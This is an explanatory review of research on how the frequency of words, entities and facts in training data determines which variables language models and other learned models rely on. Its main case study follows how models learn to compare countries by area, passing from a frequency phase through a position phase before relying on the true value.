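# How training-data frequency shapes which variables learned models treat as important

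## What it means for a model to rely on a variable

A machine-learning model learns from examples. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to predict how a text continues; an image classifier learns to name what a picture shows; a game-playing agent learns which moves bring reward. The examples contain many factors that could affect the output, and the trained model responds to some and ignores the rest. A model asked whether France or Brazil is the larger country could answer from the two areas, from how often each name occurred in its training text, or from which name comes first in the question. These rules often give the same answer, so we can't tell from a right answer which rule the model used.

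A *variable* is a factor that a model's output may depend on. A model's *reliance* on a variable is the degree to which its output changes, or becomes harder to predict, when someone changes or ignores that variable. Reliance depends partly on whether the variable appears in the training data, how often it appears, and how often it affects the right answer. This matters to developers because some variables they want a model to consider, such as an animal's welfare, may appear in very little of its training text.

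### Training and average error

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error at that position, the *loss*, is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and one quarter gives 2 bits, so lowering the loss by 2 bits means giving the right token four times the probability. Training runs the model on a batch of text, averages the loss, calculates which small change to each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) would lower that average, makes those changes, and repeats with the next batch. Image classifiers learn in the same way, with categories in place of tokens, and agents learn from average reward.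 Nothing in the procedure specifies which variables are important.

Developers train language models in stages. *Pretraining* covers a vast, mixed body of text. *Midtraining*, in the working definition of *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), is any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised material such as code and mathematics. *Post-training* turns the resulting model into an assistant, using demonstrations of wanted answers, comparisons of better and worse answers, and rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining, plus a further stretch of long documents. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training used 45 billion tokens,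 which is under 1 per cent of the total. But during each stage only that stage's batches enter the average, so a variable that is rare in the data overall can be common during one stage.

### Frequency times benefit

Because the loss is an average over examples, using a variable lowers it by roughly the share of examples in which the variable matters, multiplied by the error it removes in them. Suppose one variable matters in 1 of every 1,000 examples and removes 2 bits of loss in each. Using it lowers average loss by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 bits. Another variable matters in half of all examples but removes only 0.01 bits in each, so using it lowers average loss by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 bits. The second variable lowers average loss 2.5 times as much as the first, even though the first removes 200 times as much loss in each example where it matters.

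In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that prediction breaks up into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. If skill *k* is used in a share *p<sub>k</sub>* of examples, and having it lowers the loss on those examples from *b* to *a*, then it lowers the average loss by *p<sub>k</sub>*(*b* − *a*). If *a* and *b* are the same for all skills, the best order to learn them is from most to least frequent. To test this, they made 500 small puzzles, some far more common than others, each asking whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an odd or an even number. Networks with more parameters or more data solved more of the puzzles, roughly from the most common to the least, and each puzzle had an approximate amount of data below which networks did not solve it at all. In language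 models trained on real text, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. This suggests that a typical prediction draws on several skills, so it is much less clear which of them to credit for an improvement.

The product also leaves out difficulty, which *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) includes. The examples that need a missing computation all push the parameters in a similar direction, while the other examples have no systematic effect, so progress per step grows with *p*, the share of examples that need the computation. The time to acquire the computation is proportional to κ/*p*, where κ is how hard it is to acquire given what the network can already do. Among 64 puzzles of matched difficulty, the more frequent ones tended to be learned earlier (a rank correlation of −0.80). When difficulty varies, a network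 can acquire a rarer but easier computation before a common one.

Both variables in the worked example lower the loss, and a network with enough capacity and training can learn both. How much each variable lowers the loss matters when capacity or training is limited.

The method used to update the parameters also matters. Plain gradient descent, which moves each parameter in proportion to its averaged gradient, is slow on text because rare words together make up so much of it. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) shows that Adam, a widely used method that rescales each parameter's updates separately, is less affected by this problem. But methods of this type give the very rarest tokens too little probability, as Kar (2026) explains in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. They divide each update by a running estimate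 of recent update sizes. For a rare token, this estimate is largest just after the token appears, so the upward correction is heavily damped. The many small downward corrections in the long gap that follows are damped less and less. In Kar's simplified model, a token ends up with about 3 per cent of the probability its frequency warrants if the gap between its appearances is ten times the length of the estimate's memory. Larger batches shrink the effect, so in a big training run it should affect only extremely rare tokens.

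### Three ways of being rare

Word frequencies in text follow a *Zipfian distribution*, in which a few words are very common and most are rare. In the textbook form, the frequency of the *k*th most common word is proportional to 1/*k*. Country names follow a similar pattern. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the corpus used to train OLMo-2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. "Rare" can also mean something other than a low count.

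If writers seldom mention a variable, that is little evidence that it is rare in life, because they leave out what readers take for granted. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) points out that writers pass over likely events and discuss unusual ones at length. Few people bother to write that a banana is yellow, and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when it comes in many. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large text-only models overcome some of this reporting bias.

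Other variables are *always present but seldom decisive* because they move together with something else. Large countries get written about more than small ones. In Chan and colleagues' data, the correlation between a country's mentions and its area is 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so picking the more famous of two countries is a workable way to pick the larger one. Area determines the right answer in every such comparison, but once a model relies on fame, using area as well can only remove the errors that fame leaves. Suppose the two rules agree in 98 examples out of 100, and a wrong answer adds 3 bits more loss than a right one. Using area then reduces the average loss by only 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 bits, even though area determines the right answer in all 100. More data of the same kind would not change this figure, but a larger share of *distinguishing cases*, examples in which the two variables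 call for different answers, would raise it.

Under these conditions, a model often learns a *shortcut*, a rule that works on most training data but fails when circumstances change. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that relies on texture and so might mistake a hairless cat, with its wrinkled skin, for an elephant. The paper distinguishes a variable's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its *availability*, how easily a given kind of model can extract it from the input. A model can rely on a more available variable even when another is more predictive.

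Finally, a variable may be absent from the training data. Training then pushes the model neither toward using the variable nor away from it, and what the model does when it first encounters the variable depends on the other rules it has learned. Absence is hard to tell from scarcity by behaviour alone. Chan and colleagues trained some small models with no purpose-written comparisons of countries and others with such comparisons at 0.01 per cent of the data. Neither group learned to answer by area. The natural text still mentioned the countries, so the first group's data lacked the task but not the names. Training does affect an output that is absent from the data. A token that never comes next is a wrong guess at every position, so training keeps pushing its probability down.

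### Representing a variable without relying on it

A network's internal activity can contain information about a variable, called a *representation* of that variable, whether or not the network's answer depends on it. Researchers usually test for a representation with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the variable's value from the internal activity. They train the probe on many inputs for which they know the value, then test it on new inputs. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method, since the probe is a separate model with its own training.

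The gap between what probes can read from a model and what its answers reflect can be very wide. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six language models whether negated statements about which country a city is in were true. It scored probes and answers on the same scale, where 0 is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means that true and false come out in reversed order. The probes scored 4.54 on every base model, before post-training. The answers scored only 0.80 for the OLMo 2 base model and −0.88 for the Apertus base model, and both models answered "False" nearly every time. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, their answers rose to 3.36 and 4.54, while the probe scores did not change. Two of the other base models answered perfectly even before fine-tuning, so the gap is common enough to worry about but not inevitable.

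Frequency may be part of the explanation. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data and found 2,685 requests in the OLMo 2 set to judge whether a statement was true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The official fine-tuning made answers to the second kind of question worse on average. When he added 2,000 correctly labelled examples made from news articles, the score on unseen articles of the same kind rose to 4.28, compared with 0.13 with random labels. But the same examples pushed answers about short chat messages below chance. So a small training signal can change which represented information a model uses to answer, and that change can make its answers worse on other kinds of text.

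Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report a similar split in medicine. A probe on the model Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous patient cases from harmless ones almost perfectly (98.2 per cent on a measure where 50 is chance), while the model's replies caught 65 of 144 hazards. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the probe may have relied on where the cases came from. Physicians had composed 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a rule that only detected the source would sort 320 of the 400 cases correctly.

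To test whether a model relies on a variable it represents, researchers alter the input or the model's internal activity. In *activation patching*, they copy activity from one run into another and check whether the answer changes to match. Laubrock copied states from the fine-tuned Apertus into its base version, at the positions after the statement, and the base model's score rose from −0.87 to 4.15. *Steering* is a cruder method that pushes an internal feature up or down, sometimes far beyond any value it takes naturally. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) shows how steering can mislead. One published feature of Google's small Gemma 2 model tracks whether a name is unfamiliar, and pushing it hard makes the model decline to answer, but setting it to values that occur on ordinary inputs barely changed anything. So a feature can track a concept, and change behaviour when forced,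 even if the model makes little use of it. Failed interventions also need careful interpretation, because when several parts of a network carry the same information, removing one can leave the behaviour intact.

### Measuring reliance from outputs

Researchers often have only a model's outputs to work with. They can then fit a *regression*, a statistical formula that predicts the model's choice from candidate variables. Chan and colleagues remove one variable at a time and record how much worse the formula predicts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) uses a regression on surface cues, including the popularity of the two items and their order, and compares it with the numbers the model gives when asked. The cues could predict a choice better than the model's own numbers, though the numbers did relatively better in larger models. When two variables move together, removing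 one at a time makes both look less important than they are, because the remaining variable can substitute for the one removed.

A *conflict test* makes the variables disagree, for instance with a picture that has the shape of one animal and the texture of another. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, note that this shows which cue a model follows when the two disagree, but not how much its ordinary performance depends on either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that such pictures separate the cues imperfectly, since the "texture" also carries colour and parts of the outline, and that they force a choice between two options. The alternative is to *suppress* one cue and measure the loss of accuracy, but blurring a picture to suppress texture and warping it to suppress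 shape may destroy different amounts of useful information. Earlier suppression tests suggested that shape mattered more to a standard type of image classifier. When Jiang and colleagues matched the two kinds of damage on a common scale, all five classifiers of that type lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed.

Asking a model which variables it relies on is the easiest method, but it measures what the model says, which can also differ from what it relies on. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to weigh the attributes of options in set ways, then asked them what weights they used. Their reports correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, so the reports were informative but not reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute a model named as decisive matched the one that best explained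 its choices in 57 per cent of decisions about drugs and 70 per cent of those about policy, although near ties between attributes account for some of the mismatch. A more direct check is to change a single factor and see how both the decision and the explanation change. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a man who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's verdict on him but the explanation never mentions secrecy, the model relied on a variable that it left out of its explanation.

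## How language models compare countries and other entities

A model asked whether France or Brazil is larger might choose the country that appears more often in its training data, the one named first, or the one with the greater area. France appears 211.5 million times in the corpus behind OLMo-2 and Brazil 67.3 million times, so the first two rules favour France. The third favours Brazil, which covers 8.51 million square kilometres to France's 552,000. Chan and colleagues tracked which of these rules best describes a model's answers throughout training. They then altered the training data of small models to test whether the data cause the pattern.

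### Separating three rules that often agree

The nine tasks in the study cover countries, US states, US universities, films and well-known people. In one task the model has to pick the country with the larger area, in another the person born more recently, and in another the film that earned more. Each task also has a reversed version (the smaller country, the person born earlier), which makes 18 variants. The model is given the beginning of a sentence, such as "By total area, among the two countries France and Brazil, the larger country is", and the name it gives the higher probability counts as its choice.

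For each saved stage of training, or *checkpoint*, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the model's choices. In slightly simplified form, the probability that the model picks the first-named country is

p = σ(b + w<sub>f</sub> log(n<sub>1</sub>/n<sub>2</sub>) + w<sub>v</sub> log(v<sub>1</sub>/v<sub>2</sub>)),

where n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of times the two names have occurred in training so far, v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub> are the true values (here the areas), and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For France and Brazil, in that order, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is +0.50 for mentions and −1.19 for areas. So a positive weight w<sub>f</sub> pushes the prediction towards France, and a positive w<sub>v</sub> pushes it towards Brazil. The constant b stands for position. Because the model sees every pair in both orders,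 a liking for France as such cancels out, and b picks up only a preference for the first or the last name.

The study measures reliance on a variable by its *drop-one accuracy*, the number of percentage points of accuracy the formula loses without that variable. If the full formula predicts 85 per cent of choices and the formula without mention frequency predicts 70 per cent, mention frequency has a drop-one accuracy of 15. The dominant variable at a checkpoint is the one with the highest drop-one accuracy. The researchers also tried other variables, including population, GDP and how often the two names occur together, but the three in the formula gave the best fit.

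This measure understates the importance of mentions and area because the two are correlated. Position is independent of both by design, so its importance is not understated in this way.

### How much task data a small model needs

The controlled experiments used models of 163 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Models this small do not learn to compare countries from ordinary text, so Chan and colleagues added sentences that state the right answer to a comparison in the exact wording of the test. They trained each model for two passes over a dataset of about 1 billion tokens, with comparison sentences making up 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per cent of the total.

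| Share of comparison sentences | What the model's choices followed |
|---|---|
| 0% | Frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.01% | Frequency, then position until the end |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Frequency, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

The frequency phase was nearly the same in all four conditions. It peaked at step 200, after roughly 50 million tokens, and had faded by step 1,000. The amount of task data affected only what came afterwards. With 1 per cent task data, the position phase vanished, and area had a drop-one accuracy of 18 by the end of training.

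If a comparison sentence takes about 20 tokens, even 1 per cent of the data contains some 500,000 of them, or around 20 for each of the 23,220 possible pairs of countries. At 0.01 per cent there are only about 5,000, so most pairs never come up. At that share, there is also little incentive to learn the comparisons. Guessing between two names adds 1 bit of loss at the answer, but the answer is only about one token in 20 of sentences that make up 0.01 per cent of the data, so learning to compare perfectly would lower the average loss by at most 0.000005 bits.

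Chan and colleagues interpret the result as a threshold density of task data, below which learning the comparison doesn't reduce the loss enough to displace the simpler rules. That may be right, and other experiments have found such thresholds for storing facts, but four conditions are too few to distinguish a threshold from slow learning. If the time needed to learn something is inversely proportional to its share of the data, as Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat argue, a model that needs 2,500 steps at 0.1 per cent would need about 25,000 at 0.01 per cent, but the runs stopped at 7,560.

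With 20 sentences per pair, a model could also memorise the answers. To check this, the researchers trained another model on the 1 per cent mixture but left a random fifth of the pairs out of the comparison sentences. The importance of area rose to a similar level on those unseen pairs, so the model had learned something that extends beyond the pairs it saw. It may not have learned the areas themselves, because each country still appeared in comparisons with many others, and a model could work out a ranking from these sentences alone.

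### Making every country equally common

The second experiment tested whether the uneven frequency of names produces the frequency phase. Chan and colleagues kept comparison sentences at 0.1 per cent and made the distribution of country names either Zipfian or roughly uniform, separately for the ordinary text and for the comparison sentences. The most common country had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest when both distributions were Zipfian, and 11 times as many when both were roughly uniform.

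With Zipfian ordinary text, models comparing areas or GDP went through a strong frequency phase whichever distribution the comparison sentences had. With uniform ordinary text the phase was much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when both kinds of text were uniform. Area had the opposite pattern: it became important earliest, and ended up most important, when both distributions were uniform. (In an earlier workshop abstract, Chan and colleagues wrote that the first phase "disappears" under uniform data. The full paper's "weakens" is the safer description.)

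For birth years, by contrast, the distribution in the comparison sentences mattered more, perhaps because ordinary text mentions individual people so rarely. In the Zipfian text, the most common person had 9,598 mentions and the rarest had none, compared with 165,998 and 26 for countries. A small batch of purpose-written sentences can therefore change a person's total far more than a country's. This exception fits the general claim quite well, since in both cases the phase depended on the text that supplied most of the difference in frequency.

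This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, but the intervention changed several things at once. Equalising mentions means the model can no longer use fame to predict area. It also gives the model far more text about the rarest countries, which could speed up learning even if fame had never been a competing rule. The researchers also had to select different passages to equalise the names. They note that this might remove text about United States politics and add text about tropical fruit in Madagascar, with effects unrelated to frequency. They suggest that flatter distributions could make pretraining more efficient. I would treat that as a hypothesis to test on bigger models, because a developer who flattened a real corpus would also change its subject matter.

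### The same order in OLMo-2

OLMo-2 is useful for this kind of research because its developers published the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. Chan and colleagues studied four model sizes (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters), examining 26 checkpoints from the main pretraining stage of each. These models were not trained on purpose-written comparison sentences.

In comparisons of country area, frequency was briefly important at the start of training in all four models, followed by position. Area became the dominant variable after about 1 trillion tokens in the 13B model and about 400 billion in the 32B model. The 1B and 7B models never learned the task, even though both trained on almost 4 trillion tokens.

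The accuracy figures show something that the drop-one figures conceal.

| Model | Best accuracy in the first 20 billion tokens | Lowest accuracy after that | Accuracy at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7% | 44.3% | 60.9% |
| 7B | 68.0% | 45.9% | 64.7% |
| 13B | 68.2% | 53.4% | 74.4% |
| 32B | 61.5% | 54.3% | 84.5% |

All four models became worse at comparing countries before some of them improved. They shifted from relying on frequency to relying on position. Picking the more famous country is right more often than not, but always picking the first or last name is right exactly half the time when every pair appears in both orders.

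For the other tasks, the researchers concentrated on the 32B model. At its first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was dominant in 15 of the 18 variants. The model later skipped a phase on some tasks, and on some even this model had difficulty learning the right rule, but when two phases appeared they mostly came in the order frequency, position, true value. The direction of the position bias varied. After 84 billion tokens, the model picked the second-named person in both orders for 72.5 per cent of pairs in the birth-year task. At the end of the stage, it still picked the first-named university in 37.2 per cent of pairs when asked which had more students. It gave the right answer in both orders for 78.1 per cent of pairs in the country-area task at that point.

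The first public checkpoints come billions of tokens into training, so they might miss most of the frequency phase. Chan and colleagues therefore retrained the 1B model from scratch for 1,000 steps. Frequency dominated in seven of the nine tasks at every point they checked. The true value led in the other two, films' earnings and states' populations, but mostly by small margins, which the researchers attributed to noise.

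The larger models show the same sequence as the small ones, which makes a common cause plausible. But the evidence that the data caused this sequence comes only from the small models, because nobody retrained OLMo-2 32B on a corpus with uniform country names. The comparison also covers only one kind of task.

### Why frequency comes first and never quite goes away

The correlation between mentions and area is r = 0.62. If the logarithms of the two followed a joint normal distribution, picking the country mentioned more often would find the larger one in about 71 per cent of random pairs (½ + arcsin(r)/π). The early accuracies of 67 and 68 per cent are slightly below this.

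But the models don't seem to adopt the rule because it works for comparisons. The small models went through the same frequency phase when their data contained no comparison sentences. At the first OLMo-2 32B checkpoint, frequency was also dominant in eight of the nine reversed tasks, where the more famous name is usually the wrong answer. A model that had learned "famous means large" should pick the less famous name when asked for the smaller country.

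A likelier explanation is that any language model first learns to give common words a high probability, whatever the question. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied this in 1,418 checkpoints of models with three architectures and 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each model gave to words in ordinary sentences absent from its training data. Then they tried to predict these probabilities from three statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to that of the words before it.

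These statistics explained the most variation in a model's log probabilities, between 86 and 98 per cent, early in training, when plain word frequency had its greatest influence. Afterwards that influence fell and the influence of the preceding words rose. The fit also declined, most of all in the largest models, though it stayed at or above 50 per cent after the first few dozen steps (128 in the smallest model). The 98 per cent figure therefore describes models that have learned very little, and doesn't apply to finished ones. Even the 50 per cent figure covers only the probabilities of ordinary words, so it doesn't show that these statistics explain half of what a model can do.

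The result explains why frequency should dominate first in the comparison task, since the model has to produce a country's name and at that point has learned little except which names are common. Position is harder to explain. Chan and colleagues propose that each phase reflects the easiest useful variable to learn at that point (ease of learning matters in image classifiers too). But position isn't useful for these comparisons, so if it helps, it must help elsewhere, for example because a name that has just occurred in a text is likely to occur again. A model that learns to repeat recent names would then have to produce one of the two names in the comparison, and the choice could easily depend on their order. The researchers raise the related possibility that the bias comes from the circuits that copy earlier text, but they leave it to future work.

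Frequency also keeps some influence after the model has learned the task. Chan and colleagues grouped country pairs by the ratio of the right answer's mentions to the wrong answer's. Late in training, their small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more famous name. The models must also lean towards the more famous country when they are unsure, because ignorance of obscure countries can't fully explain this result. Each pair contains a more famous and a less famous country, whichever is the right answer. Michaelov and colleagues similarly found that in ordinary prediction, even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the preceding words justified. Training puts little pressure on a model to completely remove the lean towards famous names, because it gives the right answer in most comparisons and comparisons are a very small part of the text.

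Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, found that word frequencies also matter for much broader tests. They measured how well a corpus matches a test by the cross-entropy −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q(w) is a word's share of the test and P(w) its share of the corpus. A low value means that the words common in the test are also common in the corpus. They then removed from one large web corpus the documents that raised this value most, and trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from what was left. Accuracy on the seven targeted tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit the cross-entropy fell, while average accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. But documents that share a test's vocabulary usually share its subject too, so this experiment, like equalising the country names, can't separate the effect of the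 words from that of the content.

### Finished models that know the answer

A model that picks the wrong country may simply not know the areas. The researchers behind *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* tested for this in ten finished models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked each model for the numbers as well as for the comparison, on ten subjects that included the length of rivers, the height of buildings and the heat of chilli peppers. If the models had simply compared the numbers they gave, they would have been right considerably more often than they were. The smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than chance. (The scoring was a little generous to the numbers: when a reply contained several, it counted the one closest to the truth.)

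To find out what the models used instead, the researchers built a set of questions in which the more popular item, judged by Wikipedia page views, was the larger one half the time. They balanced three other factors in the same way: which item came first, whether the larger item's name was closer in meaning to words like "largest", and whether the model's own numbers for the two items implied the right answer. They also made all four factors independent of one another. For each factor, they divided the model's accuracy when the factor favoured the right answer by its accuracy when the factor did not. Accuracies of 60 and 50 per cent, for example, give a ratio of 1.2.

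Order had the largest effect of the surface cues in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for similarity to words like "largest". The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size to about 1.5. These results agree with the position phase in OLMo-2 and suggest that popularity has a modest but persistent effect in finished models. Balancing separates only the four measured factors from one another, so some other property of popular items could still explain part of the popularity effect.

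How much harm the popularity rule does outside a balanced test depends on the subject. In the study's comparisons, the more popular country had the larger population 68 per cent of the time. The more popular building was taller 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, and the more popular chemical element had the higher atomic number 24 per cent of the time, because the familiar elements, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are light.

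Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but compared entities less accurately. The bigger models were better at using their numbers when the numbers were likely to give the right answer. When the numbers and the surface cues pointed to different answers, the 32B models tended to follow the numbers if the two numbers were far apart and the cues if they were close. In these models, the average gap between the numbers differed by 0.79 standard deviations between choices that followed the numbers and choices that followed the cues. In the 1B models, the difference was only 0.04. Relying on a cue such as fame is reasonable when two rivers are about equally long or the model's figures are unreliable, but the smallest models did so almost regardless of either condition.

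### Common and rare numbers

Several years earlier, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that frequency influences arithmetic. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, they counted how often each number occurs in the training data of GPT-J-6B, where even the rare numbers they tested occur millions of times. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, a less common number. With two worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth, by 77.6 points for multiplication and 16.8 for addition.

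Part of the gap between common and rare numbers is probably due to difficulty, since common numbers are often small or round and so easier to multiply. One result suggests that frequency matters less once a model has a reliable rule. Converting decades into years only requires adding a zero, and after eight examples GPT-J-6B did it almost perfectly, with only a small gap between common and rare numbers.

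*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) extended the point from numbers to whole tasks and answers. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words, although the procedure is the same. It counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 appears much more often in text. It also decoded well when a cipher shifted each letter by 13 places, which is common online, and poorly when the shift was 12.

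Frequency may affect how models represent numbers as well as how they answer questions. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, 2026) counted the whole numbers up to 10,000 in four training corpora and measured how quickly the counts fall as the numbers get larger. It then measured how much the internal activity of nine models trained on these corpora squeezes large numbers together, like marks on a ruler that get closer towards one end. Models whose corpora had relatively more large numbers showed less squeezing, and models with less squeezing compared numbers more accurately. The evidence is correlational and covers only four frequency patterns, one for each corpus.

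### Models that reason before answering

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so they can recall facts and apply a procedure one step at a time. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did far better on rare versions of tasks than earlier models had, and on the original tests it scored about as well on the rare versions as on the common ones. The difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. On the cipher, accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. In forming acronyms, o1 was almost perfect on both the common and the rare version (100 and 99.9 per cent) but used far more reasoning tokens on the rare one.

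The evidence on popularity bias in more recent models is mixed. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions while varying the popularity of the wrong options. It emphasises a correlation of −0.89 between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option when every wrong option is more popular than the right one. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because in this version any mistake, even a random one, selects a more popular option. Accuracy is a better measure, and Llama-3-8B showed no sign of bias on it, scoring 45.5 per cent when the right answer was the least popular option and 44.9 per cent when it was the most popular. Between the same two conditions, however, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 58.7 to 67.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55.4 to 64.6 per cent. Gaps of about nine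 points in strong models are hard to dismiss, although the wrong options differed in more than popularity.

*ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify things from indirect associations when the name is hidden. Frontier models did better on popular entities in every category, while models with about 8 billion parameters showed this pattern less consistently. Reasoning helped because models could first work out the hidden name and write it down, which turned the problem into ordinary recall. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that popularity affects what models can state about an entity more in some models than in others. Llama 4 Scout showed almost no effect, but it recalled only 6 to 8 per cent of the facts at every level of popularity, which left little room for a difference.

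*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* provides the most direct evidence on comparisons, from tests of Qwen3 models. Letting the models reason first raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. The effects of order, popularity and word association became negligible in the 8B and 32B models, though order still had a strong effect in the 1.7B model. In many of the examples the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer first and then produce figures to support it. In others, it recalled different figures from those it gave when asked directly. For example, when asked for the heights of Mount Davis and Grand Colombier, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 and 1,686 metres, which would make Grand Colombier lower. While reasoning about which was lower, it recalled 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis, whose true height is 979 metres.

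## How often a fact must appear before a model stores it

A model can't compare two mountains by height unless it has stored their heights, and many facts are rare in the training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study whose size is public, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. The smallest models often repeated a few very common items. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

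Researchers call the many rarely mentioned facts the *long tail*. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models answer questions more accurately about entities that appear in more training documents, and later work has found the same for many kinds of fact. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on new Korean words and found higher accuracy for words with more mentions in a large corpus. Among words with the same number of mentions, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher for each year the word had been in use before the model's training data ended. A count of mentions in one corpus is therefore an imperfect measure of what a model was trained on.

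Average accuracy over thousands of facts would rise smoothly even if a model learned each fact abruptly, after a different number of appearances, so a smooth rise doesn't show whether individual facts have thresholds. To find thresholds, researchers have to look at smaller groups of similar facts or control how often each fact appears.

### Relations encoded as a linear map

One group of researchers looked at how models encode whole relations, such as the one from a country to its capital. Inside a model, the subject of a sentence ("France") has a representation *s*, which is a long list of numbers. The model produces its answer ("Paris") from another list, *o*. For some relations, a single formula approximately turns *s* into *o* for every subject:

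o ≈ βWs + b

Here W is a grid of numbers that stretches and rotates the list, b is a fixed shift and β is a scaling factor. The same W and b must map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. The researchers estimated W and b from eight example pairs by measuring how small changes in *s* change *o* inside the model. A model could instead store each pair in a form that no single map captures.

They then tested whether the model's answers depend on this structure. They ran the map backwards to find an edit to the representation of Miles Davis that should make the model say he played the guitar instead of the trumpet, and checked whether it did. The *causality score* of a relation is the share of such edits that produce the intended answer, so it measures an effect on the output, which a probe does not.

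The researchers applied this test to 25 factual relations in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two early OLMo models (1 billion and 7 billion). For the OLMo models, they counted how often the subject and object of each pair appeared in the same training sequence, across about 2 trillion tokens of training text. They repeated the comparison at eight checkpoints. A relation's average co-occurrence count correlated with its causality score at r = 0.82. The correlation was weaker for mentions of the subject alone (0.66) and of the object alone (0.59), so how often the two appear together matters more than how often either is mentioned.

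| Model | Average co-occurrence count above which the mean causality score exceeded 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Within each OLMo model, the co-occurrence threshold was about the same at every stage of training. A very common relation could pass it after 41 billion tokens, but a rarer one could pass it only much later. The two larger models had lower thresholds than the small one, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size, and GPT-J was also trained on a different corpus.

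Each of these figures is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so OLMo-7B doesn't need 2,000 sentences about France and Paris to learn that Paris is the capital. The threshold also concerns how the model encodes a relation, not whether it can recall the facts. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars when its prompt included five examples, although stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was 44 per cent, so the model had learned most of these facts without a consistent linear map.

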